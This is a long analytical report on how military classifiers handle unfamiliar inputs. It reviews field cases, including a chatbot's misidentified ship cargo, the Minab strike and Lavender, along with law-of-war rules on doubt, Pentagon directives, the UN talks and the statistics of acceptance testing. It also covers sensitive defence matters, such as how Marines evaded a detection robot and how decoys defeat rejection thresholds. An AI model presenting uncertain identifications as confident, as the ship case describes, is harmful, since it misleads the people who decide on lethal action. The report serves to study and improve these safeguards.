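A check that ignored the reported confidence might have worked. The aircraft's camera angle is known, so software could compare it with the angles in the training data, as Shaya proposes for radar. In this trial, the check would have flagged nearly everything. The operators would have seen "unknown" instead of wrong labels, which is safer, but they would still have found few missiles.

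HotHardware blames poor training rather than the algorithm itself, and suggests using artificial images to make up for the shortage of pictures of Chinese and Russian missiles. Training on more angles would probably have raised the 25% accuracy, but it would not necessarily have corrected the 90% confidence, because a network trained on more angles can be just as overconfident at an angle its developers left out.

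This is the best-known field result on a learned military recogniser, but it consists only of two rounded percentages from one general's remarks. There is no published count of the images, no breakdown of errors into missed missiles and false detections, and no statement of whether 90% was an average. HotHardware calls the 90% figure a "confidence interval", which is a different statistical quantity. The gap between 90% and 25% is wide enough to matter even if both figures are quite imprecise, but no engineer could set a threshold from them.

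### Marines in a cardboard box

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which engineers working for DARPA spent six days training a robot's detection software on US Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, they placed the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected from about 300 metres away. Two somersaulted the whole distance, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight.

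The Marines were as unfamiliar to the software as the bulldozer was to the four-vehicle classifier, but a rejection threshold would have made no difference. The software had to detect a person before it could take any other step, and it detected no one, so by default it continued as though the road were empty.

A first stage that reported any moving object, without trying to identify it, might have helped because it would have had a good chance of detecting a box crossing the road. The classifier could then have rejected the box as unfamiliar, and a message such as "unknown object, moving, 200 metres" would have been useful. Such a detector also reports dogs, litter and swaying branches, which gives the operator more false alarms to check.

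Scharre presents this as an anecdote. A test with eight people on one day is little evidence of how often such software misses people, and the Marines knew exactly what they had to beat. An enemy who had captured one of the robots would know this too.

### The Chinese ship, 2026

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran in spring 2026, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

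Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* is the longest retelling. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard intelligence report format. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found out how the analyst had produced it.

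The chatbot was doing a classifier's job because it had to identify a set of goods. It is less clear whether the goods were unfamiliar, since CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The manifest may have listed something the model had never learned about, in which case the error resembles the bulldozer case. Or it may have listed an ordinary industrial part that also has a use in weapons work, and the model chose the more alarming of two known possibilities. A system that rejects only unfamiliar inputs would not have prevented the second kind of error.

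A chatbot can express doubt, but no account reports whether this one did. Even if its first answer included a "possibly", the word could have been lost in the second step, when the software rewrote the answer as an official report. Readers further up the chain would have had no sign that a model had supplied the identification. Ynetnews notes that decision-makers are used to treating the standard report format as reliable.

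If the model had abstained, the outcome would probably have been different, provided the analyst had passed the abstention on. The analyst might not have done so. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that, according to some intelligence officials, the rapid adoption of AI has put analysts under pressure to produce and share information faster. An analyst in a hurry can reword the question until the model gives an answer. A late human check stopped the operation when the default action, preparing a boarding party, was nearly complete.

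All these accounts go back to one CNN story with anonymous sources, four of whom described how far the preparations had gone. The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* attributes the account to the Department of War, which would make it an official admission. This looks like a mistake, because Ynetnews and The Indian Express say the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. Nobody has publicly established whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. One of CNN's sources said similar errors have occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but no details have come out.

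### The school in Minab

Reported findings on the US strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 point more to old records than to a recognition failure, although commercial models marked the same building as a target in Vals AI tests. United Nations investigators put the dead at 157, about 123 of them children, according to The Western Journal. The Western Journal also cites a Bloomberg report that the military's internal review blamed outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and too much reliance on the Maven Smart System.

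Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that the military complex next to the school would have been a deliberate target, one that planners choose in advance from intelligence and satellite images. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports, citing the Los Angeles Times, that investigators found that the military had missed an analyst's note about the school and that its systems did not exchange information.

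If those accounts are right, a rejection rule could not have caught the error, because such rules screen out images that look unfamiliar and the error was a years-old label on a target list that had since become false. The useful check for that kind of error is the age of the entry. The mention of flawed imagery leaves some room for a recognition error, but the review is unpublished and no report describes any classifier's output for the building. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation, compared the strike with the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in the 1990s, which resulted from bad map information and involved no AI.

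### Drone boats that stopped

Stopping after a rejected input can also be dangerous. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen uncrewed boats had rejected their inputs and gone idle during a Navy test off California that May. The boats used software from Anduril, a US defence company. Idling was the fail-safe, but it left the boats adrift and a hazard to other vessels, and sailors warned of a danger to life. Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development and do not point to fundamental flaws in its technology.

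A boat's control software can receive operators' commands as well as sensor readings, and refusing a command is different from rejecting an unfamiliar image. The test is therefore poor evidence about classifiers, but better evidence about default responses such as stopping. Stopping is sensible for one boat on an empty sea, but when a dozen boats stop together among crewed ships, other crews have to steer around them and somebody has to retrieve them.

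The same thing could happen with a classifier, because unfamiliar conditions such as a new theatre, a sandstorm or a new kind of jamming tend to affect every vehicle in a formation at once. Suppose each of twelve vehicles stops when it rejects its input, which happens 5% of the time. If the rejections are independent, all twelve will stop together about once in four million billion occasions, but if fog causes them, all twelve may stop whenever there is fog. Designers who test one vehicle at a time will not see this, and an enemy who learns what triggers the stop can trigger it on purpose.

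A formation needs a default response that accounts for its surroundings, such as moving slowly away on the last safe course or handing control to a person. Both options require more of the software than stopping does, and each may fail in a different way.

### Lists of people in Gaza

The disputed systems in Gaza classify people and buildings. In 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared their material with The Guardian, reported testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers about one of them, Lavender. The officers said it processed large amounts of data to identify possible junior members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 men. The army reportedly approved its wide use after checking a sample of its results and finding 90% of them accurate.

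If the 90% accuracy rate held for the full list of 37,000 men, about 3,700 of them did not belong on it. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. At that pace, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours. Another source defended the practice for low-ranking targets, saying that an army at war cannot devote much manpower to each one and has to accept some error.

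The Israel Defense Forces denied the central claim, saying they use no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. They said the software is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and does not contain a list of operatives approved for attack. They also said analysts must examine each target independently, under the army's directives and international law.

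The two accounts differ on whether there was a classifier at all. If the officers are right, the system worked by resemblance, and the people most at risk were those who resembled a militant in the data, such as a civilian who bought a militant's old phone. A rejection rule would help little here, because it flags people who resemble nobody in the training data, and this civilian resembles the wrong group. The published testimony doesn't explain how the system reached its conclusions, so it is unclear whether it could return "unclear" as a result.

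The evidence is slightly firmer on a second system, the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other targets to analysts. An after-action report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the Gospel had data on targets but lacked data on what wasn't a target, because the army had discarded intelligence that analysts had examined and judged not to be a target. The institute's vice president later said he hoped the army had corrected this.

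Without a record of rejected targets, a developer has no confusers of the kind that Flynn and colleagues used to train and test their radar classifier. The buildings that analysts examined and cleared would have been ideal, since they had looked suspicious enough to check.

Haaretz, an Israeli newspaper, reported in 2026 on internal documents about Server in the Sky, software that runs on board Hermes drones. It detects and classifies targets and determines whether to pass the information to command centres, aircrew or ground forces. If the software passes on only objects it can classify, nobody on the ground will learn about those it detected but could not classify.

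### The cases side by side

| Case | What was unfamiliar | Could the system reject? | Default action | Would rejection have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | A friendly jet whose IFF did not answer | No "unknown" for such a track in the published accounts | Fire in self-defence within about a minute | Probably, if the crew had then waited |
| US Air Force trial, 2021 | A near-vertical view, and several missiles instead of one | Not reported | None, as it was a trial | Fewer wrong labels, but few missiles found |
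| DARPA exercise with Marines | People in a box, in a tree costume or somersaulting | It had nothing to reject | Carry on as if nobody were there | No |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Unclear, because the cargo is unknown | A chatbot can abstain, and whether this one did is not reported | Prepare to board | Probably, if the analyst had passed on the doubt |
| Navy drone boats, 2025 | Inputs that the software would not accept | Yes | Stop and drift | The rejection caused the problem |
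| Lavender, Gaza | Reportedly, people who resembled militants | Not reported | Disputed: a 20-second check or an independent examination | Doubtful, since these people would look familiar |

### Gaps in the record

Six cases in more than twenty years are too few to calculate a rate, and they are not a random sample. A crash leaves wreckage, and an air force that has lost crew wants to know why, but a mislabelled truck that nobody checks leaves no such evidence. The Chinese ship became known because officials checked again and someone then told CNN. Successful rejections are just as hard to see, because when a crew holds fire on an "unknown" that turns out to be an airliner, there is no accident to investigate. A list of accidents therefore can't show how often rejection saves lives.

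Patriot is the only case with enough published data to calculate an error rate. The Defense Science Board published the number of coalition sorties, and the two mistaken shootings amount to one for every 20,500. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for Maven, the chatbots on GenAI.mil or the Israeli systems.

The cases also lack a human baseline. The Western Journal cites a 2021 argument by Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, that AI could reduce civilian deaths from misidentification if it became better than people at identifying legitimate targets. Work pointed to an analysis of civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan, in which misidentification accounted for about half of the casualties examined. The analysis counted human errors and tested no machine, so it does not show whether AI would identify targets better.

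None of the investigations gives the system's score for the object it misclassified or the threshold in force at the time, so outsiders can't tell whether a stricter threshold would have caught the error or whether the object scored as highly as a real target. The Tornado inquiry managed without scores because investigators had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, witnesses on both sides and rules they could read. An inquiry into a learned classifier would need the original input and the exact version of the model, since a later version may label the same input differently. Developers update systems such as Maven so often that a review begun a few months after an accident would need an archive of old versions.

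Two of the 2026 cases may yet produce such a record. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked the responsible inspectors general to investigate both the ship report and the Minab strike, and to be more open than usual about the results. They also want the inspectors to have unrestricted access to any similar cases not yet public. *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, summarizes CNN's coverage of the requests.

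## Military policy and the law of war on doubtful targets

The law of war has a rule for doubtful targets in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty adopted in 1977 that more than 170 states have joined. Military policies on AI came decades later, and most deal with unfamiliar inputs only indirectly.

### The rule of doubt

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52, an attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian object, such as a place of worship, a house or a school, is being used for military action must presume that it is not. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

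This resembles a rejection rule with a built-in default action: the attacker treats the person as a civilian and does not attack.

Whether the law permits an attack depends on the target's status, but a classifier usually identifies types of object. It may correctly identify a vehicle as a pickup without indicating whether fighters are using it. Conversely, soldiers can be certain that they may shoot back at a tank that is firing on them, even if it is a new type unfamiliar to all their classifiers.

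The presumption for objects also has a gap. It covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as schools, so an attacker must know roughly what an object is before deciding whether it is covered. If the software labels an object only as "unknown vehicle", it isn't clear that the presumption applies, and the attacker may have to rely on the duty to verify instead.

The rule also applies only when someone has a doubt. When a closed-set classifier labels a bulldozer "T-72, 93%", it may remove the doubt that would have protected the driver. Something similar may have happened at Minab. If the reports of an outdated target entry are right, the planners had no doubt to trigger the rule, even though the building was a school.

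### How much doubt

The Protocol sets no numerical threshold for certainty. If any doubt ruled out an attack, attackers would need 100% certainty, which neither soldiers nor classifiers reach. In *Galić*, its 2003 judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an attacker must not target a person when it is not reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and with the information available, that the person is a combatant.

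A developer cannot derive a rejection threshold from the legal standard "reasonable", because Chow's rule requires a value for d, the penalty for a rejection relative to a wrong label, and the law does not specify that value.

The legal test also applies to one attack at a time, while an error rate describes many. If a munition wrongly accepts 1% of the civilian vehicles it examines as targets, it will attack about 100 of every 10,000. Each attack might look reasonable on the information available at the time, but the people who fielded the munition could have predicted the total. The rule of doubt doesn't settle whether that total is acceptable, so other duties have to, including the duty under Article 36 to review whether a new weapon would be lawful.

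### States that contest or qualify the rule

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. In its 1992 report to Congress on the Gulf War, the Pentagon objected that the presumption for objects moves the burden of proof from the defender, who knows how a building is used, to the attacker, who often doesn't. The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual went further and denied that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, contains any presumption of civilian status.

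A July 2023 revision to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This is close to the rule in Additional Protocol I, but it depends on what the information indicates rather than on whether any doubt remains. An overconfident classifier could be a problem under either rule, because its label is part of the information commanders have.

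When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and does not override a commander's duty to protect their troops. France made a similar declaration about the safety of troops in 2001. Israel, India and Turkey have not joined the Protocol.

These conditions matter most for the ship's gun, because the crew could die if it holds fire, and much less for a munition circling over a parked bulldozer, which threatens nobody.

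### Directive 3000.09, clause by clause

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once someone activates it, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator.

Many of the classifiers that armed forces use fall outside the directive. It excludes unarmed platforms, such as an underwater vehicle that only takes sonar images, and systems that are not weapons, which seem to include document sorters and the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo. It does cover software that identifies targets and cues them to an operator, if it is part of a weapon system.

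A munition that searches an area for any T-72 would count as autonomous, because operators of semi-autonomous weapons must select individual targets or "specific target groups", and under the directive a model of tank is not such a group. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case, in which an operator sends a drone swarm after a particular tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search for the individual tanks. If it does, its classifier has to distinguish them from everything else in the area.

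The directive's definition of "failure" includes malfunctions, jamming, spoofing, decoys, other enemy countermeasures and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. It therefore covers all the sources of unfamiliar inputs, which are new objects, new conditions, faulty sensors and deception. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the start of a nearly identical list when the Pentagon issued the first version of the directive in 2012.

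Under the definition, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. It does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging, so a developer can't comply by setting the threshold so high that the system rejects everything. The directive doesn't specify an acceptable level, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

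The clause closest to a rejection rule requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other environmental and operational constraints that match what commanders and operators intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

These are two of the default actions that can follow an "unknown", holding and asking a person, but the trigger is different. If a munition confidently labeled a bulldozer "T-72" inside the right area and at the right time, nothing would trigger a stop. Developers could make the clause more useful by treating the classifier's training conditions as one of the constraints. For example, with Shaya's check on the radar angle, the system would ask for help whenever the angle was too far from those in its reference images.

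Asking an operator for input also requires a radio link. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly select and attack targets where radio control is unavailable. Under the American rule, a weapon without a link would have to stop if it could not stay within its constraints.

The directive requires tests to give sufficient confidence that a system works as anticipated in realistic environments, against adversaries who adapt. They must include analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour and, for AI, confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new input data. A held-out class test would serve this purpose, but the directive doesn't require one and leaves test methods to other guidance.

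Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the officials must verify that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, which for a classifier would include confusers. Before fielding, they must verify that somebody is monitoring for changes in the operational environment, the data inputs and the use of the system. This monitoring requirement is the directive's clearest reference to unfamiliar data, but it concerns changes over time, so a monitoring programme may detect that a whole theatre looks different and still miss a single unfamiliar object, such as a bulldozer.

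Human-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks do not need this review if they engage only equipment, not people. The ship's gun would be exempt, though the testing rules still apply to it.

**Changes to an approved weapon.** A system needs a new review if its algorithms, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. Moving a classifier from Germany to a desert could require one. Retraining it every few days is harder to judge, because each change may be small but the twentieth version may behave quite differently from the approved one.

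In urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. The rule on stopping or asking for operator input would still apply, because it also appears elsewhere in the directive, but officials would no longer have to verify that the weapon follows it before fielding.

When the Pentagon issued this version, Michael Horowitz told reporters that it was not a major policy change and prohibited no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). Horowitz, a co-author of the aircraft identification studies, then directed the Pentagon's emerging-capabilities policy office. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Both descriptions fit its treatment of unfamiliar inputs, because it identifies the problem and assigns responsibility for it but doesn't forbid fielding a weapon that cannot reject such inputs.

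### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI that requires the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Associated Press reported that the new version should account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities. The Pentagon's 90-day deadline passed on 3 September.

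No revised directive appears to have become public by early December. Just Security described the review as still under way in July. In late September, Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, a Bulgarian summary of reporting by The Washington Post, described the 2023 update without mentioning a successor. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported plans for a new drone headquarters in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, and the milestones she lists do not include the directive.

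The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without releasing it, so outsiders can't tell what, if anything, has changed. The clause to check in any new version is the one on stopping or asking, which is the 2023 text's only rule on what a weapon must do when it encounters a situation it can't handle.

Congress may act separately. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. A law would be harder for the Pentagon to change than a directive, but it would not help a person who has authority over an attack when the classifier has mislabelled the target.

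### The AI strategy and the targeting doctrine

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that, as quoted by Eisner, aims to make the department an "AI-first" force. In the strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not behave quite as its makers intend. Arms Control Today also describes an order that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints.

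That order concerns refusal and doesn't obviously prohibit abstention, such as a model's statement that it cannot tell a school from a barracks. But a vendor under pressure to reduce refusals could also reduce abstentions.

In April, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for choosing what to attack, without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the unclassified but unpublished document and reported on it in June. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. It adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

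This would change what happens when nobody responds. If a human has to initiate the attack, the bulldozer is not attacked when the analyst is busy or unsure. If the software initiates it, the analyst has to notice the wrong label and intervene in time to prevent the attack. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. By that account, the chapter describes a possible future, not current practice.

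The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, holds commanders responsible whatever tool they use, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Bloomberg's account doesn't mention any rule for objects that software cannot identify.

One passage suggests that AI could corroborate reports from several platforms by comparing their data. This helps only to the extent that the platforms make different mistakes. Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 20% of bulldozers as tanks. If their errors are independent, both will misclassify the same bulldozer 4% of the time. If developers trained them on the same images, the figure could be close to 20%, and a commander would see two systems agreeing on the wrong answer.

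### British and NATO principles

The British Ministry of Defence set out five principles for AI in 2022 and issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024 to put them into practice across the department. Under the reliability principle, systems must perform as expected within acceptable parameters, and the department must keep reviewing those parameters, particularly when a system learns or when units deploy it in new contexts. The phrase "new contexts" refers to unfamiliar conditions more directly than most such documents do. The principle does not give a figure for acceptable performance or require systems to have an "unknown" output.

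Britain also holds that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. This standard leaves room for a ship's gun supervised by an officer, but how it applies to most other weapons is open to argument.

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. Its reliability principle, which closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, calls for explicit, well-defined use cases and for testing within them. Such testing can miss unfamiliar inputs. If the use case is "identify armoured vehicles in open country", a test that includes only armoured vehicles could appear complete. Another NATO principle, governability, requires the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour. A person can switch off a classifier that keeps mislabelling bulldozers only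 after noticing the errors.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. A group of government experts, the CCW GGE on LAWS, worked on a text from 2024 to 2026. The December 2025 version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text*, would have had states refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully. It also called for context-appropriate human judgement and control.

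In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, welcomed the draft as a record of where states had begun to agree. Within weeks, American and Russian diplomats had secured several deletions, according to The Washington Post. Fakti's summary describes about 15 hours of closed work between the two delegations. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, a Ukrainian summary of the same report, lists the requirements that weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably" among the deletions. The diplomats also removed a provision for a person to check AI-identified targets, though Fakti's wording limits this to certain military targets.

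The deleted words were probably the most important in the draft for unfamiliar inputs. A weapon that behaves well on known vehicles and arbitrarily on new ones is not predictable, and a human check is the legal version of the "ask a person" default. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must still verify their targets under Article 57, but the deletion leaves states free to argue that software can do the verifying.

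The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks. Turkey said, in a statement recorded in another UN transcript, that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control.

The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons, and any text would come in 2028 at the earliest and may not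 be binding.

| Text | Unfamiliar inputs | Anything like rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Implicit, as doubt about whether a target is civilian | Yes, the attacker must treat a doubtful person as a civilian |
| Directive 3000.09 | Named as causes of failure, such as decoys and unanticipated situations | In part, because a weapon that can't stay within its constraints must stop or ask |
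| Targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Not in the reported passages | Not in the reported passages |
| British principles | Implicit in "new contexts" | No |
| NATO principles | Implicit | Only switching off after unintended behaviour |
| UN experts' text, September 2026 | "Predictably" reportedly deleted | Human check on certain targets reportedly deleted |

### Binding limits or faster fielding

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross argues that autonomous weapons need binding limits because their users will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest.

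The theory gives this argument some support. Fang and colleagues proved that no single method can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input, so an army cannot test a weapon once and certify it for all future objects. But the proof allows detection to succeed when the possible inputs are limited, and a weapon that attacks only warships in a closed patch of sea encounters far fewer unfamiliar objects than one that searches a town. The proof therefore supports restrictions on place, time and type of target more clearly than a ban on a whole technology. A ban on "unpredictable" weapons would also need a threshold for how much unpredictability is too much, and the rule of doubt lacks a similar threshold.

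Opponents of tighter rules argue that slow decisions also endanger people, such as those on a ship under missile attack or a base under drone attack. A Pentagon announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, directs officials who approve counter-drone systems to treat delay as an operational risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the necessary information. Officials must give written reasons for denying a request, but the announcement mentions no such requirement for approving one.

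This is a reasonable response to drones that change every few months, but it creates an incentive to approve requests. Officials must also use earlier approvals and test data to speed up comparable decisions. A test at a base with few birds and one kind of drone may not reliably predict how a system will perform at another base, even if the two requests look comparable on paper.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a September hearing in Washington where critics raised this concern. Human review does little if the reviewer has no time to do it.

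Others, including Robert Work in 2021, have argued that machines could misidentify targets less often than people do. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI might help fix targeting problems, for instance by automatically comparing targets with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person. Such a check could catch a building that closely resembles the classifier's training data but is marked as a school on the map.

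Whether machines would make fewer errors than people depends on how often unfamiliar objects appear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine misidentifies 2% of familiar objects and 50% of unfamiliar ones, while people misidentify 5% and 15%. If 2% of objects are unfamiliar, the machine is wrong about 3% of the time and people about 5%. If 30% are unfamiliar, the machine is wrong about 16% of the time and people 8%. The error rates are equal when about 8% of objects are unfamiliar, so advocates of machines and of human control could both be right about different wars.

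To get the real numbers, someone would have to test people and software on the same objects, including some that neither has seen before. The published figures from the Army's 2024 comparison of Maven with human analysts do not separate familiar objects from unfamiliar ones.

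## How these systems are tested, audited and bought

Neither the law of war nor Directive 3000.09 sets a maximum error rate for a classifier, so the buyer has to set one in its requirements, the clauses that state what a system must do and how testers will check it. If an army requires a munition's classifier to identify the T-72 with at least 90% accuracy, a closed-set classifier can meet that requirement while labelling every bulldozer a T-72, as long as the test includes no bulldozers.

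### Writing a requirement for rejection

A requirement for rejection has to cover the operating conditions, the kinds of unfamiliar input that testers will try, the largest error rates the buyer will accept, and the default action. For a munition that searches for T-72s with radar, it might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Radar looking down at 15 to 45 degrees, over farmland and towns, in dry weather and snow |
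| Unfamiliar inputs to try | Other tanks, other tracked military vehicles, civilian vehicles, images from a damaged sensor, decoys |
| False acceptance | Below 1% for each kind except decoys, shown with 95% confidence |
| False rejection | Below 5% for T-72s within the operating conditions, shown with 95% confidence |
| Default action | Do not attack. Send the image to an operator if there is a link, and otherwise keep searching |

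The operating conditions determine which T-72s the system has to name. A T-72 seen at a radar angle of 60 degrees falls outside them, and the contract should state how testers score it. Counting the answer "T-72" as a false acceptance would penalise the supplier for being correct, so it is probably simplest to exclude these images from both error rates and report them separately. The conditions are also more useful if the munition can check them itself, as it could with the radar angle.

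This example sets no limit on how many decoys the classifier may accept, because a rejection rule will accept many of the convincing ones. If the buyer demanded a limit of 1%, honest suppliers would not bid. Testers can still try decoys and report the results to commanders.

The supplier should fix one threshold before the test, and testers should measure both error rates at that threshold. Otherwise the supplier could quote a low false-acceptance rate from a strict threshold and a low false-rejection rate from a loose one, even though no single threshold achieves both.

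The right limit on false acceptance also depends on how common unfamiliar objects are. Suppose the buyer wants at most 1 in 100 accepted labels to belong to an unfamiliar object, and the system accepts 95% of familiar objects. On the home range, where 2% of inputs are unfamiliar, a false-acceptance rate of 47% would meet that target. In the new theatre, where 30% are unfamiliar, the rate could be no higher than about 2.2%. A buyer who sets the limit for the home range alone could end up with a system that accepts far too many unfamiliar objects in the theatre.

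Testers have to check the default action too. They could test the whole weapon with an image of a bulldozer and confirm that it doesn't attack, that the operator's screen shows "unknown", and that no later program has replaced that with the highest-scoring label.

### Showing that a rate is below 1%

To test the false-acceptance limit, testers show the classifier unfamiliar vehicles and count how many it accepts. Suppose it rejects all of them. If its true false-acceptance rate were exactly 1%, it would reject each vehicle with probability 0.99 and reject n vehicles in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. The testers want such a lucky run to have a probability of at most 5%:

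0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.07

To show with 95% confidence that a system's false acceptance rate is below 1%, testers need 299 trials without a false acceptance. For other limits, dividing 3 by the limit gives the approximate number of trials, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The 95% confidence means that a system with a true rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of having a rate below 1%.

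A test that allows no failures is hard on good systems. A classifier with a true rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the limit, would still fail about one time in four. The example requirement applies the limit to four kinds of unfamiliar input, and this classifier would pass all four tests only about 30% of the time. Testers can allow a few false acceptances if they run more trials:

| False acceptances allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
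|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

A supplier with a good product should want a longer test. Testers have to fix the number of allowed failures in advance, because if they keep adding trials after each failure until the total looks acceptable, they will pass too many bad systems.

The false-rejection limit needs separate trials with T-72s. If the system rejects no more than 38 of 1,000 images, testers have shown with the same confidence that its false-rejection rate is below 5%. A system with a true rate of 3% would pass this test about 94% of the time.

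### Why similar unknowns count for less

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose testers take 30 radar images of each of ten unfamiliar vehicles, and the classifier rejects all 300. If it rejects one image of a bulldozer, it will probably reject the other 29, because they show the same blade and perhaps the same patch of ground. In the extreme case, where every image of a vehicle gets the same result, the testers have in effect run only ten trials, and ten successes show only that the rate of failing to reject unfamiliar vehicles is below about 26%.

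Most real tests fall somewhere in between. Statisticians describe how alike the results are within a group by the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 when images of the same vehicle are no more alike than any others and 1 when they always give the same result. With m images of each vehicle, the effective number of trials is roughly:

total images ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ, the correlation between results for images of the same vehicle, is 0.2, the 300 images give about as much information as 44 independent trials, enough to show a failure rate below about 6.6%. Taking 1,000 images of each vehicle instead of 30 would raise the equivalent number of trials only to about 50, so adding vehicles helps much more than adding images. The testers can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because every result is the same. They need earlier tests in which the classifier made mistakes.

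A claim about new types of vehicle would strictly need 299 types, while ATRNet-STAR, the large radar collection of civilian vehicles, has 40. Even different types may not be independent, since armies often build several vehicles on the same hull. Nobody has a list of everything the munition might meet, so the testers choose which types to try, and the 95% confidence covers only the population they sampled.

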